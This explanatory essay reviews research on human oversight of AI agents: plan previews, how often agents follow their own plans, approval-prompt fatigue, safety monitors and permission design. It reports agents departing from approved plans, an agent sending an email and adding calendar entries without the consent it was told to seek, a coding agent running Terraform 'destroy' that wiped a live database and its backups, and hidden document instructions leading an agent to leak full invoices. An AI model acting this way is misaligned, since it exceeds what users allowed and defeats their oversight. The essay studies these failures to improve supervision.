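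This result is evidence against announcing only the next action. A driver who hears only that the car is braking still has to find out why, and mentioning the obstacle lets the driver know to look at the road. Adding the reason made the preview more useful but somewhat less comfortable for drivers. The messages were short, though, and braking for an obstacle is easy to explain. Explaining why an industrial controller is adjusting eight valves at once would take more than two words.

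People may not have time to read longer explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts worked with an agent on decisions with moral consequences and could ask it to explain itself. They seldom did, mainly because they felt short of time, and they found the explanations useful mostly in retrospect. When they did ask, it was usually because the agent disagreed with their first decision. With the fastest version of the agent, they felt overwhelmed and thought they learned more by watching it than by reading its explanations.

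Experts who ask for an explanation only when they disagree with the agent save time, and the explanations may prevent some needless overrides. But asking this way may do little to catch mistakes that the expert and the agent both make, because the expert then has no reason to ask.

### When a clearer model hides its mistakes

Researchers can directly measure how opaque a system's next actions are by asking people to predict them. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* uses this kind of test to evaluate explanations of a simulated car's decisions. But an experiment with apartment prices showed that people who can predict what a system will do may still fail to spot its mistakes.

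In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people online estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two features of an apartment or eight. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its estimates. Those who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow them more closely when doing so would have helped.

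Seeing the model's formula made its large mistakes harder to correct. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not.

Suppose the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom. The two extra bathrooms then add $700,000 to the estimate, although few buyers would pay that much more for them in a one-bedroom apartment. The sum is correct, so checking it won't reveal the mistake, which is applying the formula to such an unusual apartment.

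Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the cause was information overload, and that participants who were taking in the formula paid less attention to the apartment itself. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual features helped people correct the model. That supports their explanation, but another possible cause is that a visible formula makes an estimate seem more carefully reasoned than it is.

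The task differs from supervising automation. Participants were not property experts, their mistakes harmed nobody, and each estimate was separate rather than part of a sequence of actions. The display showed how the model calculated a price, not what a machine would do next. A preview with less detail, or one that showed an obviously absurd result, might not distract people in the same way.

At Tapestry, an understandable formula had the opposite effect, and experienced staff overruled it too readily. They had their own ideas about why sales had changed, while the online participants had little knowledge with which to question the model's price. Understanding the formula did not help either group tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. If the overload explanation is right, a preview of a routine action could be brief, and the display could emphasize only what makes the present case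 unusual, such as a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

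## AI agents that show a plan before they start

Unlike the model that priced apartments one at a time, an AI agent may take dozens of actions on a single task, and each can change what the later ones do. Many agents therefore write out a plan and wait for a person to approve it, which lets the person preview the whole task before the agent starts. However, in the largest experiment described here, people trusted flawed plans as readily as sound ones, and other studies found that agents often don't follow their plans.

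### Why an agent can't know all its later actions

An AI agent works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the task and a record of what the agent has done so far.
2. The model chooses an action, such as listing the files in a folder.
3. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The model reads the longer record and chooses again, until it judges that the task is finished.

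An agent's later actions depend on results that don't exist when it writes its plan. It can plan to delete duplicate files, but it can't name them until it has listed the folder. Like a model predictive controller, the agent may also be right to drop a planned move when new information comes in.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent's plan is usually just part of the text the model reads, and nothing forces the model's next choice to match it. The plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate in that text.

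### One folder, three kinds of plan

Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear out a team's shared folder by removing duplicates and archiving old files. The agent could show the manager three kinds of plan.

A full plan lists every step in order:

1. List all the files.
2. Find files that have the same name.
3. Delete the extra copies.
4. Move files that nobody has opened for two years to the archive.
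5. Send the team a summary.

A conditional plan also includes what the agent will do if something goes wrong, such as "If a file fails to copy to the archive, I will stop and keep the original."

A preview of the next few steps covers less of the task than a full plan, but in more detail. After listing the folder, the agent might show that it is about to delete "Budget.xlsx" from "Old drafts" and keep the copy in "Finance".

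Each kind of plan would expose different mistakes.

| Mistake | Full plan | Conditional plan | Next few steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent treats files with the same name as duplicates, though their contents differ | Yes, in step 2 | Yes, in step 2 | Only if the preview compares the contents |
| The agent archives contracts that the team still needs | Only if the manager happens to think of them | Only if the manager happens to think of them | Yes, when their names appear |
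| The archive fills up and the agent deletes files it failed to copy | No | Yes, if the manager notices that no rule covers this | Only if the preview shows the failed copy |
| The agent deletes files before making a backup the manager wanted | Yes | Yes | Only if the manager knows that no backup exists |
| The agent departs from its plan and deletes another team's files | No | No | Yes, if the preview shows the actual commands |

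A short preview could also cause a mistaken override. A manager who sees that the agent is about to delete "Budget.xlsx" may stop it, even though an identical copy will remain. The full plan would show that the agent is deleting only extra copies. The manager may therefore need the full plan to understand an action's purpose and the short preview to see which files it affects.

A plan or preview doesn't help if the person overseeing the agent doesn't read it properly. A list of 400 files to delete encourages people to approve it without checking, so the agent could group the routine deletions and highlight unusual ones, such as a file someone edited yesterday.

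### Flawed plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card, booking flights and setting an alarm. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Its plans were right for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

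About half the participants could edit the plans before the agent started, while the rest had to accept them. Within each group, about half could check and correct each action as the agent worked. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

Among people who couldn't edit the plans, the averages imply that about 87% trusted the plan, whether it was right or flawed. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right plans from flawed ones, was therefore close to zero. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust match the plans' quality any better.

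The clearest failure came in a task with two currency transactions. The plan put both in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. About 84% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it, even though a tutorial had explained this limit. The plan looked complete because it included everything the user had asked for. Even among people who could edit it, only 10% to 13% got both transactions done correctly.

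The scoring makes people look somewhat worse than they were, because it counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. The plan for the credit card task was flawed, but trusting it was fairly reasonable because the agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

The opposite happened when the agent planned a trip to Japan. Its plan was right, but without human involvement it completed the task correctly only 6% of the time, mainly because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the plan. When people could check each action, the success rate rose to 23%, so most of them still missed the mistake or failed to fix it.

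People also edited plans that were already right and made them worse. All three of these plans started with a quality score of 5 out of 5, and their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. For the alarm task, editing cut the success rate from 95% to 75% among people who could not correct the agent's actions later. People could read the plans in full, so hidden steps can't explain these mistaken overrides. The editing buttons may have encouraged some of these overrides, because participants might have thought the researchers expected changes.

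Editing the plans and checking the actions also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

He and his colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan. They also suggest letting the agent work through the whole task in a simulation first. Either could have exposed the currency mistake, because the user would have seen two requested transactions but only one planned action.

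### Writing the plan together

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent write the plan together. The agent can browse the web, write code and handle files. It proposes a list of steps in plain language, and the user can edit them or ask for a new version. The agent doesn't carry out any step until the user accepts the plan.

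Twelve people tried the system for an hour, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the cost of aquarium tickets. Seven are reported to have edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Planning together can therefore let the operator give the agent information that only the operator has, before the agent acts without it and the operator has to override the action.

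Five participants complained that the plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step, a flaw that hid the missing currency transaction. Another participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but let it continue, saying, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The study had no comparison group without a plan and did not count mistaken overrides or missed errors. It therefore shows how people used joint planning but not whether the planning led to better decisions.

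In a separate test, a language model played the user. When this simulated user could help, the agent's success rate on a set of research questions rose from 30% to 52%. But the simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The gain is therefore stronger evidence that useful knowledge helps than that reviewing a plan does.

### How often agents follow their own plans

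If an agent's actions don't match its plan, a person can approve a good plan and still get actions that nobody reviewed.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether agents follow the plans they write, using three open-weight models. The agent wrote a plan, then worked in the usual loop with the plan available to it. A run counted as faithful only if the agent carried out every step that software could check, in the planned order, though it could take extra actions in between.

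Between 12% and 68% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and type of task. The rate fell sharply as plans got longer, as these results for Qwen3.6 show.

| Type of task | 3 steps or fewer | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
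| Fixing software bugs | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

Part of this fall is arithmetic. If an agent has the same chance p of following each step, its chance of following all n steps is pⁿ. With p at 0.77, that gives about 31% for plans of 4 to 5 steps, 18% for 6 to 7 and 10% for 8 to 10, very close to the Mind2Web results. On those tasks, the agent may have been just as likely to follow each step of a long plan as of a short one, but it had more chances to depart from the long plan.

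On the same assumption, a preview of the next two steps would be accurate about 59% of the time, and a ten-step plan about 7% of the time. This is a good reason to refresh previews as the agent works. But the measure is strict, because it treats skipping one harmless step the same as abandoning the whole plan. The three models were also not the most capable available, and stronger ones may follow their plans better.

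Software can make an agent keep to the structure of its plan. When Oota and colleagues did this, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software bugs. However, the best method for the household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising attempt, so much of the gain on those tasks may have come from the extra attempts. An agent deleting files from a real folder can't safely try several plans unless it works on a copy.

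### What agents leave out

Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent that had to fix bugs. The plan came from the agent's instructions. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and test the fix.

They scored how well the agent followed the plan with the formula

C = (A × B × F)^(1/3)

A is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and B is the share it carried out in the right order. F is 1 if the agent did only the planned kinds of work, and falls if it added others. If an agent finds the code and fixes the bug but tests nothing, A and B are both 0.5 and F is 1, so C is about 0.63. That score may look fairly good even though the agent never checked its work. An operator would learn more from a list of the skipped steps.

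Some departures from the plan were sensible. An agent running on GPT-5 mini often skipped the test to reproduce the bug when the bug was easy, but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. In other cases, following the plan did harm because the agent wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its fix without ever passing the test. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, although the answer may have been in its training data.

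But runs that followed the plan more closely usually had better results. For two of the four models, runs that solved the bug had followed the standard plan significantly more closely than runs that failed. Removing the plan lowered the success rate for all four. A plan that lacked an important phase could be worse than no plan, so holding an agent to its plan is useful only if the plan is good.

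Liu and colleagues also repeated the plan to the agent every five steps. This raised the success rate for all four models, but only one followed the plan noticeably better. The reminders may have helped mainly by bringing the agent back to the task when it had started exploring irrelevant files.

### When the agent should ask again

In the shared folder example, suppose the archive fills up halfway through the task. The agent could depart from the plan by compressing the remaining files before moving them. This is good replanning, because the team still has everything the manager expected to keep. The agent could also depart from the plan by deleting older files from the archive to make room, but that would make the manager's approval meaningless, because the manager never agreed to lose those files.

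A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the change affects. The agent should ask again before it does any of the following:

- changes or deletes files that the manager did not approve
- does something permanent where the plan had a step that people could undo
- skips a check that the manager was relying on, such as comparing the contents of two files
- continues after learning that a reason for the plan was false, for example that the "old" files are still in use.

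It could reorder the listing of subfolders or retry a failed copy without asking.

Mozannar and colleagues use a simpler rule in Magentic-UI. Before each new instruction, the lead agent checks whether the plan still works. If it decides the task needs a new plan, it writes one and asks the user to approve it.

Requiring users to approve every change of plan can interrupt them too often. Magentic-UI changed its plan in 53% of tasks in a set of browser games, and in the user study three of the twelve participants found it excessive to approve a change they had just requested. The rule can also miss important changes, because the agent has to detect that it needs a new plan. If the agent starts deleting the wrong files but treats this as part of step 3, the user gets no new plan to approve.

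A separate program could catch that by comparing every deletion with the list of files the manager approved. That list can't exist until the agent has read the folder, so the manager would need to approve the rules at the start and the list later. With a conditional plan, the agent would have fewer further questions, because the manager would already have agreed what to do if, say, the archive filled up.

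### The cost of acting without asking

An agent can lose people's trust by skipping an agreed approval, even if what it does is right. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), 30 people read accounts of agents working for a user over a simulated week. In one account, the user tells the agent to always ask before adding a study session or reminder to a calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth day it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The entries are correct and don't clash with anything.

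Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent began ignoring the user's wishes, and rose by only 1.27 points when it went back to respecting them. In accounts where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though readers rated the agent's final action as highly appropriate, at 4.71.

In the pasteuriser experiments, too, harmless signs of incompetence lowered trust. A person who has lost trust in an agent may later stop it when it is right, but Oh and colleagues did not test that. Their participants were reading about somebody else's agent, and might have been more forgiving if they had benefited from the reminder themselves, or less forgiving if the calendar had been their own.

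Agents often misjudge how much freedom a user wants to give them. In simulations with nine models, the best, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference in only 52% of cases. Language models that rated the agents' trustworthiness seemed to give this problem too little weight. Their ratings depended more on how well the agent did the task, so a developer who relied on them could miss behaviour that people dislike.

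### Checking each step in a spreadsheet

Since a plan can be wrong and an agent may not follow it, another option is to let people inspect the work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that lists its intended actions at the start and pauses after each important change. The user sees the formula, the cells involved and the reason for the change, and can then question it, correct it or continue. PISTA groups minor operations so that it doesn't pause for each one.

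In an early test with eight people, five hesitated to correct the agent because they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps. The Starliner controllers had a similar problem when they removed a step and set off commands they had not expected. People may therefore avoid overriding automation, even when they should, if they are unsure what it will do afterward. PISTA now revises the later steps after a correction and keeps the old version so people can compare the two. Fifteen of the 16 people in the main study used this feature.

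Each of the 16 participants did one task with PISTA and another with a basic agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Measure | Basic agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 50% | 53% |
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Details in people's explanations of the agent's work | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Average length of a request to the agent | 28 words | 13 words |

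People understood PISTA's work better, felt more in control and said they trusted it more. But their results were about the same, and almost half the requirements went unmet with either agent. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". If others reacted the same way, being able to inspect each step could have led them to inspect less. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work helps people develop calibrated trust. But they did not measure whether people trusted the right steps more than the wrong ones, so the higher trust could have been overtrust.

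### What people notice while an agent runs

Outside such experiments, people can often check only a running record of the agent's work. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the record impossible to follow, and one without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

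The researchers built a side panel called Sidecar that shows choices the agent made without instructions from the user. While an agent builds an app for planning a shared meal, Sidecar might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. For the shared folder, a similar panel could show that the agent is treating files with the same name as duplicates. The manager might then stop the agent before it deletes any, provided it worked slowly enough or paused first.

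In one study, 16 people spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab with Sidecar and 35% without it. Sidecar also helped them notice gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. The study did not establish whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

Sidecar also increased users' mental effort, particularly when its suggestions went too many steps ahead. This somewhat supports keeping previews short, although many of the suggestions were ideas for the user to explore rather than actions the agent was about to take.

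## AI agents that ask before each action

Because agents may not follow their plans, many products also ask for permission while they work. An approval prompt asks a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. A programming agent may ask before it runs a command, and a browsing agent before it pays for something or sends a message.

An agent that asks before each action always shows the operator what it will do next. If operators overrode correct automation mainly because they couldn't see its next action, these prompts should solve the problem. In practice, people approve nearly all of them, and in the largest test most people approved a dangerous command too. The usual failure is therefore approving actions without properly checking them, although more informative prompts may also lead people to reject more actions that are right.

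### Why people stop reading the prompts

An agent can run hundreds of commands in a session, and nearly all are harmless. Suppose a programmer gets 200 approval prompts a day and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. The programmer will see a dangerous one about once a week, after approving roughly 1,000 safe ones. By then the programmer may have stopped reading the prompts, much as doctors stop reading medication alerts when too many are useless.

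Each prompt also stops the agent until someone answers, often while that person is busy with other work, and approving is the quickest way to let it continue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away.

Reading the prompts carefully may not help much. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* why that can mislead. Suppose an agent asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that turns source code into a program. If the project includes a malicious package, the same command could also steal the key that the programmer uses to log in to other computers, and the prompt would look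 the same.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". That symbol also stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder. A prompt showing the exact command would have helped only a user who knew that "~" also means the home folder.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners mostly understood what agents did from the changes and logs they could inspect, but were less sure what agents did out of view.

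### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan just to refine it, and those rejections don't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

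Users who approve 97% of actions aren't necessarily rubber-stamping them. If only 1% of actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The 3% rejection rate also doesn't measure how often users mistakenly override the agent, because they may reject a harmless command when they have changed their minds about the task.

A test with a planted error gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and changed the text of one approval prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

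This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but the rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests fatigue, though testers who got through many prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Anthropic didn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so readers can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones.

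Anthropic used these results to promote an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the planted commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six of those it allowed, so adding a human check would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes carefully.

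### How experienced users supervise agents

People change how they supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

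Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions might also rise because these users get fewer chances to reject an action beforehand. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before 750 sessions.

People seldom interrupt an agent simply because they think its next action is wrong. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the person already had enough help to continue alone. Counting every interruption of correct work as an error would greatly exaggerate how often operators wrongly override agents.

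### An email that nobody saw first

Watching an agent is not enough when an action takes effect immediately and nobody can reverse it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student.

| Task | How well it went | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
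|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Emailing a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the right file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to check it first: "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

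Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust more because an action is irreversible and visible to others than because the stakes are high. Choosing the wrong file could have hurt a student's grade, but the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check. But the email task also got the lowest score for how well it went, so doubts about the email itself may have lowered trust. No students used a version that previewed the email, so the study can't show whether a preview would have restored their trust or helped them catch mistakes.

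Students who said they want to approve important actions may still approve them carelessly. Their answers are good evidence of when people want a prompt, but not of how carefully they would read prompts after seeing dozens of them.

### Scoring completion and consent together

A developer could satisfy these students by making an agent ask about everything, but the agent would then be of little use. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, one of the assistants tested, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

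The tests took place in a simulated world of businesses and people, with a simulated user who answered the assistant's questions. Some tasks contained a trap. For example, the user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without having approved sending it. Each trap had a matching control in which the user did want the message sent, so an assistant couldn't score well just by refusing to act.

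| | Three models with basic instructions | Fo without its guardrails | Fo | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errands completed | 50–64% | 70% | 71% | 42% |
| Traps avoided | 59–75% | 88% | 94% | 74% |
| Controls passed | 94–95% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| User replies per control | 0.06–0.19 | 0.40 | 0.42 | Not recorded |

Fo did best on errands and traps, partly because its guardrails held back messages until the user had answered. But it was slightly more likely than the basic models to fail the controls, where the right choice was to act. OpenClaw had fewer tools, which may explain part of its lower score.

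The bottom row shows that on the controls, where the user's answer was always yes, Fo's user had to answer at least twice as often as the basic models' users. The test could not fully measure this burden, because a simulated user doesn't get tired, while a real one might start saying yes without reading. Fo's 94% therefore depends on a user who answers the last question as carefully as the first. The scoring method is still useful, because a developer can't hide excessive caution behind a good safety score.

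### Dry runs

Engineers who manage servers have long used dry runs, the kind of preview that could have warned Knight Capital's staff. A dry run shows effects better than a command does. Terraform, a tool made by the company HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud servers and databases to match a written description. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains how its dry run works:

1. It checks the current state of the servers and databases it already has on record.
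2. It compares them with the description.
3. It lists what it would have to create, change or destroy to make them match.

If the description includes three servers and the record has two of them plus an old database, the dry run would list one server to create and one database to destroy. An engineer who expected only a new server would see the planned deletion at once, without knowing how the command works.

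The list can become outdated if someone changes the system before the engineer acts on it. HashiCorp therefore advises checking again just before making the changes. An engineer can also save a plan and have Terraform carry out exactly the operations it lists.

Terraform normally shows its plan and waits for approval. But HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes an "auto-approve" option that skips approval, even when the plan includes deletions.

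### How an agent deleted a live database

In February 2026 an agent used Terraform to delete the live database of an online course platform. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who ran the platform, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud and let Claude Code run Terraform for him. He had just changed computers, and Terraform's record of what already existed was still on the old one. Terraform therefore began to create everything again, as if nothing existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked why there were so many and stopped the agent. He was right to override it, and the list helped him do so.

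He then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old record to the new computer and did not notice when the agent started using it. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's "destroy" command, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. But the old record described the live platform, so the command deleted the platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

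Terraform can list everything that "destroy" would remove, and the list would have included the live database, but there is no sign that Grigorev read such a list before the deletion. In his timeline, he blames an auto-approve command, and he writes that he was wrong to treat planning and destroying as jobs he could delegate. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but reading the list could have stopped that mistake from doing serious damage.

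Grigorev saw the agent's reason for the action, which was convincing, but not the action's effect. He now reads every plan and runs destructive commands himself.

### An attention budget

Reading every prompt takes a lot of time. If an agent produces 200 prompts a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the operator spends 100 minutes reading. If the agent asks only about the 20 actions that nobody could reverse, the reading takes 10 minutes. The operator could spend two minutes on each of the 20 and still save an hour.

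But if one of the 180 actions the agent doesn't ask about is harmful, the agent carries it out before anyone can stop it. Whether this is worse than asking about all 200 depends on how carefully the operator would have read the requests.

Suppose the operator catches 15% of harmful actions at 200 prompts a day and 75% at 20. The table shows how many of 100 harmful actions the operator would catch over a long period.

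| Harmful actions that are among the 20 | Caught with 200 prompts a day | Caught with 20 prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 | 15 | 38 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 |

With these figures, asking less often is better if more than a fifth of the harmful actions are among the 20. An operator who read all 200 carefully would catch 75 in every row, but Anthropic's test suggests that few people would read that carefully.

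### Asking only about irreversible actions

Choosing the right 20 is hard because harmful actions can look routine. Reading a private message changes nothing on the computer, but it can reveal the message to the agent's company or an attacker, and that can't be undone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on an agent whose user became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the agent asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. About four-fifths of the successful attacks involved actions that the agent could take without asking. The simulation assumed that users tire of prompts, but the difficulty of choosing which actions to ask about doesn't depend on that assumption.

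In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested fewer prompts on real people. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group got an approval prompt for each of the 18 actions. For another, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and prompted for the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the request.

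People who got 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, and those who got 10 blocked 53.9%. The shorter list saved some time but didn't improve people's judgment, even though it left out only harmless actions. Eighteen prompts in a short session may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help someone who gets 200 a day. Some participants may also have approved excessive actions because they welcomed the extra help. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

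Another way to reduce permission prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can use only certain files and connections, so the agent can work without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But the agent can still damage whatever is inside the sandbox.

### Showing the effect

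*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for improving the approval prompts themselves. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to reject it.

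Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
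| The same facts, plus a sentence that put the combined effect together | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

From the first prompt to the last, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so reviewers got better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Bias (c) fell from about 0.75 to 0.19, so they also became more willing to reject actions. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two prompts could have been due to chance, and neither worked well when the danger depended on a chain of files.

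The better prompt also seemed to produce more mistaken overrides, and these matter more when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with the short description, the fullest prompt would prevent about 3 missed errors and cause about 58 extra mistaken overrides. It would be worth using only if a missed error did at least 19 times as much harm as a mistaken override. This is plausibly true for deleting a database but probably not for renaming a file, which is another reason to save detailed prompts for serious actions.

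A prompt like this also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues take its facts from a separate record of what the agent did, rather than from the agent's own account, and check again if the action changes after approval. Their monitoring software detected 89% of violations in a separate test, so a reviewer who relied on it could be falsely reassured about the other 11%.

### Making people predict, choose or wait

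An agent could ask the operator to predict an action's effect before showing it. An operator who expects the agent to delete about ten files and then sees that it will delete 400 has an obvious reason to stop it. Making a prediction makes the operator think about the action, but it takes time, and after a few weeks people might type any number to get past the question. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of question.

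Yan had a third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, fewer than either of the other groups.

Participants had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. Setting rules may have made them feel protected. People who chose "never" did not get these prompts, so those who were prompted may have been more permissive to begin with. Some participants also joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the result suggests that choosing to be asked later offers little protection.

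A forced delay would keep the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds. Ten seconds on each of 200 prompts would add 33 minutes a day, while the same delay on 20 would add about three. But people can look away while they wait. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers shown the full log took longest and still approved more unsafe actions than those shown the combined effect. What they read probably mattered at least as much as how long they looked. A delay after approval may be more useful. If the agent holds an email for a minute before sending it, the user can still cancel it.

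### Planting test errors

An employer could occasionally insert a fake dangerous prompt, as Anthropic did, to check whether operators are reading the prompts. Suppose an operator who sees 200 prompts a day gets two fakes daily for 20 working days and catches 6 of the 40. The true catch rate is probably between about 7% and 29%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors less rare. Anthropic's experiment doesn't show this, because each tester got only one planted error and the purpose was to measure, not to train. The practice could also backfire, because operators who know that fakes are coming may reject anything unusual, including correct actions. The employer should therefore also count how often operators reject correct actions that look odd. It should also make sure that approving a fake never runs anything.

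### Letting people undo actions

If people can reverse an action, they don't need to judge it perfectly beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It also saves a copy after each step, so the agent can see what a command changed and return to an earlier state.

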